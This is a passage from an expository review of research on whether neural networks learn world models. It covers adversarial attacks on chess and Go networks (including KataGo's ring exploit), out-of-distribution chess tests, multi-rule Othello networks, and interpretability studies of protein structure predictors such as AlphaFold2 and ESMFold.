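The reply shows that transformers can learn to represent the force, but it supports Vafa and colleagues' more general point. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one given two, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's solution. To get Newton's solution, the researchers had to restrict the input in a way that suits his equations.

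### Chess games designed to cause mistakes

Average accuracy can also hide gaps in what a network has learned about the rules. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such gaps in 24 chess networks that receive each game only as a list of moves. They call a network *sound* if it never chooses an illegal move after any legal sequence. The networks with the most training data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary games.

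In the attack, a program plays White and makes only legal moves, while the network plays Black. The strongest attacker tries each legal move and picks the one that makes the network give the highest probability to an illegal reply. It succeeded in at least 97% of games against every network trained on random games. A network trained on 16 million human games failed in just under 40% of games, but in 86% when the games began with 60 random moves.

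The attack's success rates also count games in which the network wrongly declared the game over. Against one network trained on ten million random games, the attack succeeded in 97.2% of games but produced an illegal move in only 44.5%. Both errors show that the network is unsound, but they may reflect different gaps in what it has learned.

To test whether the networks use their internal board, another attacker chose the legal moves that most increased a linear probe's errors in predicting the position of the pieces. If the network picked its moves from the board that the probe decodes, disrupting that board should cause illegal moves. Against the same network, this attack succeeded in 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% for random moves.

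Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign of a weak causal link between the probed board and the chosen move. Their breakdown of errors supports that conclusion less clearly. Moves chosen to confuse the probe led the network to make an illegal move in 13.4% of games, compared with 9.3% for random moves. Confusing the probe was more effective than random moves for 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games. Some of this advantage may arise because positions that confuse a probe are also difficult in other ways.

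The network's illegal moves are stronger evidence that its internal board is only weakly linked to the moves it makes. If a wrong internal board had caused them, they should be legal on the board that the probe reads. Only 14.4% were, so most were illegal even on that board.

Two other results support the same conclusion, though the second adds little. Training the network and the probe together, to encourage a better internal board, barely affected the strongest attack, which still succeeded in 97.6% of games. The changes to the activations that would most improve the probe's answer were almost perpendicular to those that would most improve the move, but two random directions among 768 activations usually are too.

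### Why editing the board works in Othello

The Othello network seems to use its internal board to predict moves, since its predicted moves followed the edits that Li and colleagues made to that board. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports the same for models trained on several sets of rules, where directions from a probe for the classic game can edit the board in a variant almost as well as the variant's own probe. Karvonen's chess network also mostly adapted its moves when he deleted a piece from its activations.

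The main difference is which layers the researchers examined. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer. In Hazineh and colleagues' Othello network, edits that late had almost no effect, apparently because the network had already used the board by then. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reads Othello-GPT's board after layer 5, where accuracy is high. We would expect a weak link at the last layer even if the chess networks relied on a board in earlier layers.

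The experiments also measure different things. Li and colleagues changed the internal board directly and kept the moves fixed, while Balogh and Jelasity changed the moves, which alters everything the network computes from them. Their study shows that a network can choose an illegal move even when its activations contain enough information to reject it, but it doesn't show that the network uses no internal board. Editing pieces in the middle layers of the same 24 networks would test directly whether they use one.

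### Are "model" and "many rules" rivals?

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello as a process that updates a board after each move, plus a condition that determines which moves are legal. It argues that Othello-GPT learns an internal model of both the board and the rules. This description helps to separate claims about the board from claims about the rules, which the debate often conflates. The network may have a single representation of the board even if it uses hundreds of local rules to update it and hundreds more to read legal moves from it.

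Singh and colleagues found evidence for a single representation of the board. They removed the directions that a linear probe uses to read a square after layer 5, then trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the same as guessing among three states. The network therefore has no second linear copy of the board at that depth. The early rules feed into the same representation that the later rules depend on.

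The editing experiments are strong evidence that the network uses a represented board, rather than rules that go straight from the list of moves to the legal replies, because it also predicts the right moves for edited boards that no legal game could produce. The decoded neuron is consistent with this, since it changes the represented owner of three squares rather than selecting a move, and later layers can override it.

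The two descriptions conflict if "world model" means a compact procedure that works the same way everywhere on the board. A network with separate flipping rules can be right on one column and wrong on another, whereas a program with one rule is right or wrong on all of them. The network's errors may appear only in combinations that were rare in training. Chess networks that almost never make an illegal move in normal play but fail against a hostile opponent show this pattern, although nobody has traced their errors to particular rules.

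Othello-GPT's board is more than a list of legal moves, since it records discs that don't affect the next move. It is less certain that the board is also a good starting point for learning new tasks. Training on Othello made Vafa and colleagues' networks much better at learning to count discs, but when given only 100 examples with arbitrary labels, the networks did not reliably base their predictions on the board. If this is because the late layers have replaced the board with legal moves, the networks should score better on the same test when the new task takes its input from the middle layers.

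## Do the learned concepts hold when positions or rules change?

Balogh and Jelasity's attacks worked on small chess networks that received only lists of moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) built a program that won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was using enough search to beat any human player. KataGo should be much harder to fool than the chess networks. It is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, it receives the full board, and it learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Even without a tree search, its network plays at about the level of top professionals.

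### Rings of stones

Wang and colleagues trained this program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, and used it in its own tree search to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting an error rather than by playing good Go.

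The error concerns groups of stones that form a ring. In Go, a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group with two separate holes, called *eyes*, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. In the attack described on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its value head typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

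KataGo's creator, David Wu, offers an explanation for its misjudgment of ring-shaped groups in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Go players have a rule of thumb that an eye is false, and so won't protect its group, if the opponent holds at least two of the four diagonal points around it. The rule fails for a ring because the stones may stay connected around the other side. Rings are rare in KataGo's training games, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups. Wu's example shows how such a rule can fail on rings, but it doesn't identify the rule behind KataGo's error. The false-eye rule makes a ring look weaker than it is, while the attack on KataGo relies on a ring that looks stronger than it is.

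Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two positions that differ by a single stone, which closes the ring in only one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. Later training against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. The network therefore responds to the difference between a ring and a broken ring, though this comparison doesn't show that these channels cause the error.

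Search corrects far fewer of these mistakes than it does in Leela's forgotten puzzles. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. A likely reason is that the search relies on the same value head, which misjudges most of the positions leading up to the capture.

A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo bot on a public server, and he also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. People have since beaten several other top Go programs in the same way, so the weakness involves a general type of shape rather than a lucky sequence of moves.

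### Defences that last until the next attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 games in one test against the retrained network. After further training, the adversary won 47% of its games, still using rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The defending program examined 65,536 positions per move in each test.

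| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| More ring positions in training (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer in place of a convolutional network | 78% |

KataGo's network was *convolutional*, meaning its layers mostly pass information between neighbouring points, so it might have learned a local test of safety that fails on large groups. To check this explanation, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which can compare distant points directly, but it had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to deal with a difficult ring.

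In the nine rounds of attack and defence, each new defender learned to beat all the earlier adversaries. The next adversary then won with a slightly different ring, for example one with a smaller group inside. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but a defence against one ring did not reliably work against the next. The training still made attacks require more compute. Another new adversary won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

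KataGo has weaknesses besides rings. One adversary won 91% of games against a KataGo network from December 2023 that examined 512 positions per move. The adversary did this by inducing the network to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this. The network trained with that rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

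Combining both types of layer looks more promising. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), such a network reduced the original attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, this figure comes from 24 existing games, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack is fairly easy. A more meaningful test would be to train a new adversary against the defended network.

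In August 2026, KataGo began moving its training to transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks. Wu told Go Magic that added examples have corrected the vast majority of the ring positions that KataGo used to misjudge. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways to cover with examples. He says people can often grasp the idea from a few examples.

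### Chess positions outside the training data

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how a chess network handles whole classes of unfamiliar boards, rather than searching for the worst case as an adversary would. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's moves in about 525 million positions. The transformer receives the board and chooses a move without search, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal one.

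Before training, the researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Pawn promotion can produce both in real chess. They also tested Chess960, which shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns, and artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, more than any real game could produce.

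| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 3–15 knights and 2–4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network almost always follows the rules when the set of pieces is unfamiliar. In 1,000 such puzzles, it made only four illegal moves, all with *pinned* pieces, which must stay in place to shield their own king. This rule is harder to apply than the rules for how each piece moves, because it depends on whether the move would expose the king, but the network broke it in only four of the 342 puzzles that contained a pinned piece.

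Agreement with Stockfish falls much further, but this exaggerates the network's decline because many positions have several good moves. In puzzles, which usually have only one good move, agreement fell only from 70.5% to 67.7%. At the start of a Chess960 game, neither Stockfish nor the network advances a pawn by a single square, which leaves at most 12 moves. A random choice among 12 moves would match Stockfish's about 8% of the time, so the observed 22.7% agreement reflects some skill. The network's move was also among Stockfish's top ten in 88.8% of these positions, barely above the 83% expected from a random choice.

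The decline is clearer in whole games. The network finished third of six in a standard chess tournament against Stockfish's five weakest settings. In Chess960 it finished fifth, ahead of only the weakest setting, although more than 99% of its moves were legal. The decline was smaller against opponents on Lichess, where the network was better than 48.5% of players in standard chess and 42.9% in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because human players also lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish calculates as usual.

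The network did worst in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. About 96% of its moves were legal, but it came last in its tournament. The results table lists 31 wins in 250 games as White and 45 as Black, while the text reports 76 wins as Black, which is the total for both colours. The researchers find it notable that the network did better as Black, whose goal is new. But capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess too, so the network could have won some of these games without adapting to the new goal.

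### Six concepts in Chess960

The network that Lomasov and colleagues probed has the same basic design. They report that its play drops closer to amateur level in Chess960. To test whether its concepts carry over, they collected 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of their six strategic themes, labelled by experts rated above 2200. They trained three types of probe on standard positions and tested them on the Chess960 positions.

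Accuracy fell for every theme with every type of probe. It fell from 77–86% to 71–77% with the most accurate type, which finds sparse directions as Schut and colleagues did. Accuracy on knight outposts dropped from 83.6% to 72.4%, while accuracy on control of the centre dropped only from 77.2% to 72.9%. Lomasov and colleagues describe the decline as 10 to 20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but their table shows smaller drops, from about 1 to 12 percentage points.

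This type of probe is still well above the 50% accuracy expected by chance in Chess960, so much of the signal carries over. The decline may also come from the probes rather than the network. A probe fitted to standard positions can pick up details that merely accompany a theme there, such as the usual squares of certain pieces. Probes fitted only to Chess960 positions were no better on average, but they had only 240 positions for training and testing.

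### Moving a whole network to another game

Chess960 keeps the goal of chess and the way the pieces move, but Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) transferred whole AlphaZero-style networks to other boards, rules and games in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. Like the Sokoban network, these networks apply the same weights to every square, so they fit boards of any size. The Ludii system describes all the games in one format, which let the researchers match inputs such as "player 1 has a piece here" between two games and copy the weights across.

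Each network trained for 20 hours on one game. A copy then played a new game 300 times against a network that had trained on that game for 20 hours. Networks copied from a small board to a larger one often won more than half their games, and occasionally won all of them. A network trained on Minishogi, a small version of shogi, won 97% of its games of full shogi. Networks copied from a large board to a smaller one usually won less than half their games, but often won some.

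Part of the advantage of small boards may be that a network gets more training in the same 20 hours, because games on them are shorter and take less computation. Copied networks usually won almost no games after a larger change, such as a different board shape or goal.

The researchers then gave each copy another 20 hours of training on the new game. Many copies matched their opponents, and some were clearly stronger, especially in games where players try to complete a line of pieces. This comparison favours the copies because they had trained for 40 hours in total, while their opponents had trained for 20.

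Despite that advantage, many networks that moved from Diagonal Hex to Hex still won far fewer than half their games after the extra training, so the earlier training left them worse off than starting from random weights. Soemers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Both games are about connecting pieces, but only diagonal connections count in Diagonal Hex, and those don't count in Hex. Some versions of Diagonal Hex also often end in draws, which are impossible in Hex, so the value head starts with misleading predictions. The researchers did not examine the networks' activations, so their results don't show which concepts the networks carried over.

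### One network, two sets of rules

Soemers and colleagues' networks learned one game after another. *MetaOthello* reports what happens when a network learns two at once. The researchers trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on 40 million games, half from each of two versions of Othello. The move lists don't indicate which version they come from. Besides the classic game, there were three versions:

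- **NoMidFlip:** only the two outermost discs in a trapped row change colour.
- **DelFlank:** the starting position is different, a legal move has to be next to one of the player's own discs, and trapped discs disappear from the board.
- **Iago:** the rules are those of classic Othello, but the tokens for the squares are scrambled, so the token for c4 might now mean g7.

All the networks predicted legal moves almost perfectly in both of their games. The researchers fitted separate linear probes for each game and compared the directions for matching facts, such as "c4 is mine", using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarity was about 0.95 between the classic game and NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, and about 0.67 between the classic game and DelFlank.

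Using the classic game's directions to edit the network's internal board also works in both variants, even in DelFlank, where the directions are less similar. The network therefore uses largely the same board representation for both games. Similarity alone would not show this, because similar directions could still play different roles.

For Iago the similarity was only 0.03, but the two sets of directions have nearly the same arrangement. As an invented example with two activations, suppose "mine" is (1, 0) and "yours" is (0, 1) in one game, while in the other they are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Each matching pair has a similarity of 0, but a quarter turn lines up both pairs exactly. With the best rotation for each layer, the similarity between the classic game and Iago rose to 0.98. Random directions reached 0.68, because a rotation of 512 activations can be adjusted in enough ways to partly align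 even unrelated directions.

A separate test used the same rotation for every layer, applied to one layer at a time. The researchers gave the network a classic game, rotated its activations at the chosen layer and let the remaining layers finish. With the rotation at any of the first seven layers, the network's move predictions were almost perfect for the same game written in Iago's tokens. At the eighth and last layer, the predictions were accurate early in the game but got worse as it went on, since no later layers were left to process the rotated board.

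### How the network selects the rules

A shared board creates a problem when the same moves lead to different positions in the two games. Suppose Black plays on a and traps white discs on b, c and d against a black disc on e. In the classic game all three turn black, but in NoMidFlip the disc on c stays white. If every move so far is legal in both games, the network has no way to identify the correct board. Its best possible prediction weights each game's legal moves by the probability of that game.

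For example, suppose the two games are equally likely, and there are four legal moves in the classic game and five in NoMidFlip. A move legal in both should get a probability of ½ × ¼ + ½ × ⅕ = 22.5%, and a move legal only in the classic game should get ½ × ¼ = 12.5%.

The network seems to compute separately where the two boards differ. The feed-forward step in layer 4 produces a strong signal for squares that differ and almost none for the others. One attention head in layer 5 then passes the signal on, and that layer's feed-forward step also contributes. In the first four layers, probes can identify the game no better than they can from the list of moves alone, but from layer 5 onwards they are about 90% accurate.

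To test whether these parts select the rules, the researchers steered them in positions where both games were still possible. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, the classic game's moves received 48% of the probability without steering. Steering towards the classic game raised this to 68%, and steering towards NoMidFlip cut it to 1%. Steering another head in layer 5 had no effect.

Disabling the same parts reduced the total probability of legal moves from 99.9% to 96.4%. The probability of moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. Most of the lost probability therefore seems to have gone to moves illegal in both games, so these parts probably do more than select which game's rules apply.

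The network trained on the classic game and DelFlank works differently. These games diverge so quickly that, after about 12 moves, almost no random DelFlank game is still legal in the classic version. If a game remains legal in both, the network treats it as classic. In those games, the classic board is about 99% decodable at layer 5, and the DelFlank board only 67%. Steering at layer 5 has essentially no effect on the choice of rules, but steering at layers 2 and 3 changes it and partly restores the DelFlank board.

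### Separate skills or shared parts?

These results suggest that games do not occupy separate, removable parts of a network. Deleting the board representation for the classic game would also damage NoMidFlip. The choice between their rules is much more localised, so it may be possible to control which skill a network uses even when the skills share most of their parts.

Iago is a less clear case of sharing. The network's representations of the two boards have the same structure but lie in almost perpendicular directions, so it may hold two separate copies. The rotation test shows that one copy can replace the other after a conversion, but not that the same neurons process both.

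The evidence also comes from four closely related games, all for two players with similar discs on 64 squares. A network trained on chess and Go together might share much less between them. The researchers also trained each network only once, always with equal amounts of data from its two games.

Networks also don't automatically form shared parts when two games are alike. The MetaOthello networks had to predict both games throughout training, which rewards a board representation that works for both. Training only on Diagonal Hex provides no such reward, and what a network learned there often interfered when it moved to Hex. The inductive bias probe found a similar limit within a single game.

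## Do scientific specialists learn the concepts of their field?

In Othello and chess, a short program can compute the true board and the legal moves, so researchers know what a network should represent. Scientific specialists are harder to check because the right answers come from measurements, many of which are missing. The best-studied case is protein structure prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called *residues* once linked, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its function depends on that shape. Biochemists explain the fold with concepts such as electric charge, which makes residues attract or repel each other, and hydrophobicity, the tendency of some residues to end up in the protein's core, away from water.

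### From a chain to a shape

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented AlphaFold2, which takes in a protein's sequence of residues and an *alignment*, a collection of evolutionarily related sequences. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often favours a matching mutation in the other, so the alignment contains clues about which residues are close together. The network outputs a set of coordinates and an estimate of their accuracy. ESMFold needs no alignment and instead starts from the activations of ESM-2, a language model that learned to fill in missing residues in protein sequences. Boltz-2 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as drugs, and how strongly they bind.

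All three systems have a *trunk*, a long stack of similar blocks with two sets of activations. The *sequence representation* has one list of numbers for each residue, and the *pair representation* has one for each pair of residues. A protein with 100 residues has 100 lists in the first and 10,000 in the second. In each block of AlphaFold2 and ESMFold, the sequence representation updates the pair representation, which controls how much information each residue takes from the others. A final module converts the trunk's output into coordinates.

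### Chemistry first, geometry later

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) patched activations in the trunks of ESMFold, OpenFold (a reimplementation of AlphaFold2) and Boltz-1, the predecessor of Boltz-2. They worked mainly with two common shapes: the *alpha helix*, in which the chain forms a coil, and the *beta hairpin*, in which two strands run side by side, joined by a tight turn. They copied activations from a protein with a hairpin into the matching region of a protein with a helix, or the reverse. Replacing both representations in all 48 blocks transferred the shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts.

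They then took the successful cases and patched one representation in one block at a time. Patching the sequence representation worked best in the early blocks, while patching the pair representation became effective later. When they blocked the route between the two during the early blocks, patching the sequence representation no longer changed the pair representation. The two stages are less distinct in Boltz-1. After the researchers discarded invalid structures, pair patches in that model worked from block 3 to the end.

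To find out what the early stage passes on, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activations for negatively charged residues from those for positively charged ones. They used the resulting direction to steer the two halves of a helical region towards opposite charges, without changing the protein's sequence. Opposite charges on facing strands can stabilise real hairpins, and the steering produced hairpins in all three networks, mostly when applied in early blocks. Steering both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Random directions of the same size had weaker effects. Steering with a direction for hydrophobicity instead exposed the formerly hydrophobic side of a helix.

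Linear probes predicted the distance between two residues from the pair representation in the late blocks with an r² of about 0.9. Steering residues towards shorter distances in the middle and late blocks also produced hairpins, but it used a strength of 20 standard deviations, compared with three for charge, so it may have pushed the activations far outside their normal range.

The charge experiment is better evidence that the networks use a concept from biochemistry, because the effect reverses when the charges are reversed. It doesn't show that they compute an electric force, because a network that had only learned from known structures that opposite charges often face each other would respond the same way.

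### Moving activations between architectures

Lu and colleagues also tested whether one network can use another's pair representation. For each block, they fitted a linear map from one network's representation to the other's, then patched the converted activations into the receiving network. In ESMFold's most responsive block, ESMFold's own activations produced the intended hairpin in about 22% of cases, OpenFold's in 15% and Boltz-1's in 10%. Across all combinations of networks, converted activations succeeded 20% to 75% as often as the receiving network's own.

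Transfer worked better at the end of the trunk. When the researchers passed one network's final pair representation directly to another's coordinate module, 65% to 78% of hairpins survived. This resembles the rotation that converts between boards in classic Othello and Iago, but here the networks were trained separately.

However, all three networks keep a pair representation and learned from largely the same public archive of measured structures. Their shared organisation may therefore come from their design and data as much as from the nature of folding. Testing a network without a pair representation would help to separate these explanations, but Lu and colleagues did not run this test.

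### Named features in ESMFold and Boltz-2

Lu and colleagues chose charge and distance in advance. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead trained sparse autoencoders on five blocks of ESMFold's trunk and had a language model name the features. Of the features in the pair representation that fell clearly into one group, 91% described geometry, such as contact between two strands, and 9% described the sequence. In the sequence representation, 57% described geometry, but only 32% did with the prompt written for pair features. The result for the pair representation is more robust, since 99% of its features described geometry with the prompt written for sequence features.

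Probes were trained with and without the trunk's features to measure what the trunk adds to ESM-2. A probe score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Property | ESM-2 alone | With trunk features |
|---|---|---|
| Two residues are in contact | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Two strands run in the same or opposite directions | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| Residue is buried in the core | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Residue belongs to an enzyme's active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |

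The trunk therefore seems to compute relations between residues, while most of the information about individual residues comes from the language model. This comparison serves the same purpose as the raw-input baseline in the AlphaZero study.

The study also traces how features in one block contribute to features in later blocks and reports that known biochemistry supports about 73% of these links. For example, a feature for the amino acid leucine contributes to a feature for contacts between distant parts of the chain. This makes sense because leucine tends to be buried in the protein's core, where residues from distant parts of the chain meet.

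The 73% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the check only compares the features' labels with a fixed list of keywords. A link from a leucine feature counts as supported if the other label contains a fragment such as "pack", "helix" or "long-range". Those words fit a large share of pair features, so many randomly chosen links would pass too. The check also rejects some links only because the list has no entry for them. Switching features off tests the links more directly. Disabling the first feature of a link changed the second 1.42 times as much as a closely matched control in the sequence representation, and 1.64 times as much in the pair representation. The links therefore reflect real but modest influences.

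Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, trained sparse features that reconstruct both of Boltz-2's representations at once. They compared the features with UniProt, a database that records the known roles of individual residues. One feature marks the active site of proteases, enzymes that cut other proteins, with an F1 score of 0.93. In the better of two layers, 29.1% of the tested concepts had a matching feature with an F1 score of at least 0.5. Single neurons in ESM-2 matched only 0.8%, but this comparison favours Boltz-2 because it uses sparse features for Boltz-2 and raw neurons for ESM-2.

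A weighted sum of 291 features also predicted Boltz-2's estimates of binding strength with an r² of 0.528. This helps explain the network's estimates, not how strongly the molecules actually bind. Most of the ten features with the largest influence are active on the small molecule rather than the protein, and the researchers could not name them because few annotations exist for such molecules.

### Has AlphaFold2 learned an energy function?

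A protein normally folds into a shape with low free energy, and older programs search for that shape using a hand-written energy function. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold2 has learned its own energy function and uses the alignment only to find the right region to search. If so, AlphaFold2 should be able to score a proposed shape without an alignment.

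They gave AlphaFold2 a sequence and a candidate shape, which they entered through an input meant for the structures of related proteins. They then scored each candidate:

score = confidence in local detail × confidence in overall shape × similarity of output to candidate

The last factor is necessary because AlphaFold2's confidences apply to its own output, which may differ from the candidate. If the two confidences are 0.9 and 0.8, a candidate that the network leaves unchanged scores 0.72, while one with a similarity of only 0.5 to the output scores 0.36.

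The test covered 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each. Ranking the candidates by score gave an average correlation of 0.925 with their ranking by true quality, compared with 0.831 for a network built for this task and 0.760 for the hand-written energy function of the program Rosetta. When AlphaFold2 was given neither an alignment nor a candidate, its predictions were poor, with an average similarity to the true structure of 0.408 out of 1. AlphaFold2 can therefore identify good candidate structures even when it can't predict them from the sequence alone.

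Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, for any function that has its best values near the true structure and generally follows how likely each shape is. A model could pass their ranking test without learning the physical energy. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* also reports evidence of a learned energy function, but describes it as unlikely to resemble the natural one except near its minima.

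In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) weakened and slightly smoothed the weights of AlphaFold2's trunk to look for information about shapes other than the predicted one. As the disturbance grew, contacts in the protein ubiquitin broke in the order known from unfolding experiments, while random noise of the same size tore the chain apart. The method failed on KaiB, a protein that switches between two folds. AlphaFold2 predicts only one of them, and none of its five versions produced the other when disturbed. The ubiquitin result is also weak evidence that the weights encode how proteins unfold, because the contacts that break first may be the ones the network predicts least firmly.

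### Binding sites that should no longer bind

A network that has learned physics should change its prediction when the forces change. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested this on AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and two similar networks, which predict the structure of a protein together with a smaller molecule bound to it. In the main example, positively charged residues hold the negatively charged molecule ATP in a pocket of the protein CDK2. The researchers replaced the 11 residues that touch ATP and ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP should stay bound.

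| Replacement for the 11 residues | ATP bound in simulation |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and hydrophobic | 0% |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% |

The networks mostly kept ATP in or near its original place, even when this made atoms overlap. The other two versions are convincing failures, but the glycine version is not, since the simulation also leaves ATP bound much of the time. In a larger test on 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept the original position in more than half of the cases it had first predicted correctly, whichever replacement the researchers made. Its confidence was little help in identifying these errors.

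Masters and colleagues suggest that the alignment of related sequences is partly responsible. Changing a few residues hardly affects the search for those sequences, so the network may receive the same alignment as before. The task also encourages the error, because the networks have to place the molecule somewhere and they learned from measured complexes, in which the molecules do bind. That could explain why ATP stays in its usual pocket, but not why its atoms overlap with the protein's.

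Two of the networks did respond when the team replaced ATP's negative tail with three positively charged groups. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the pocket, while the other two networks' predictions hardly changed. This fits the steering experiments, in which charge influenced Boltz-1's predictions. Other signals can outweigh a concept that a network uses, as when Leela finds a winning move but plays another.

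### From structures to motion

Many proteins must move to function, but AlphaFold2 learned to predict single, static structures. In *Learning millisecond protein dynamics from what is missing in NMR spectra*, Wayment-Steele, El Nesr and colleagues (2026) tested whether AlphaFold2's pair representation also helps predict motion. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) records signals from atoms, and motions lasting around a millisecond can blur a residue's signal until it disappears. The researchers trained new models on activations from existing networks to predict which residues lack a recorded signal.

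The model based on AlphaFold2 scored 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. This beat simple baselines that used facts such as how exposed each residue is. ESM-2 reached 0.75 from sequences alone, and ESM-3, a language model that takes in both sequence and structure, reached 0.77. All three models also beat the baselines at detecting motion in residues whose signals had not disappeared.

Chauhan (2026), in *When Does Structure Help?*, compared AlphaFold2 and ESM-2 directly by fitting linear probes to their activations.

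| Task | Measure | AlphaFold2 | ESM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding strength | correlation | 0.307 | 0.449 |
| Amount of movement | correlation | 0.436 | 0.407 |
| More mobile half of a protein's residues | 0.5 is chance | 0.764 | 0.824 |
| Sites that influence distant parts of the protein | 0.5 is chance | 0.548 | 0.485 |

AlphaFold2's representation is therefore reusable, but often less useful than one learned from sequences alone. The comparison may understate its value because Chauhan ran AlphaFold2 without alignments. AlphaFold2's lead in the last row comes from only 47 proteins and is barely above chance.

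BioEmu, a Microsoft system that generates many possible shapes of one protein, reuses AlphaFold2's pretrained trunk. The trunk supplies its single and pair representations to a new module that produces the coordinates, according to *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics*. Noé reports in *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with BioEmu* that the system predicts relative free energies to within 1 kilocalorie per mole. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that this figure covers only two kinds of test, both on systems similar to the training data. BioEmu also learned from more than 200 milliseconds of simulated motion and from measurements of protein stability, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the original trunk contributed.

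### Do scientific models converge?

If different networks learn the same facts about matter, their representations might become more alike as they improve. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, using 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, including some general language models. Their main measure compares which inputs each model represents as similar. Two models count as similar, for instance, if both place ethanol close to methanol and far from benzene.

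Models that take molecules as text had representations partly similar to those of models that take the positions of atoms. Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately had representations closer to those of the most accurate model. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

The evidence supports a more limited conclusion because the researchers compared the last hidden layers, just before the output. Two models that predict the same energies well should have similar activations there, whatever they compute earlier. Training data also mattered more than design on familiar materials, where networks with different designs trained on the same data were more alike than networks with the same design trained on different data.

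Nearly all the models did poorly on large molecules unlike those in most of the models' training data, yet their representations contained almost the same information and had lost the same important details. Agreement between models is therefore not enough to show that a representation is correct.

### Checking a concept without a rulebook

When Li and colleagues edited a disc in Othello-GPT, the rules of Othello determined the correct moves, even for boards that could never occur. Newton's law provided a similar standard for the planetary-orbit experiment. No equally simple rule gives the shape of an altered protein, so Masters and colleagues had to rely on approximate simulations. Lu and colleagues produced hairpins by steering the model without changing the protein's sequence, so there is no correct answer to check them against.

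Even the reference structures for proteins are less definite than a position on a game board. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, stress that biological systems can behave very differently when their surroundings change. A measured structure shows a protein under particular conditions, and the protein KaiB, for example, has two folds. Annotations are also incomplete, so a feature active on an unlabelled residue may be a mistake or may mark a site that nobody has recorded.

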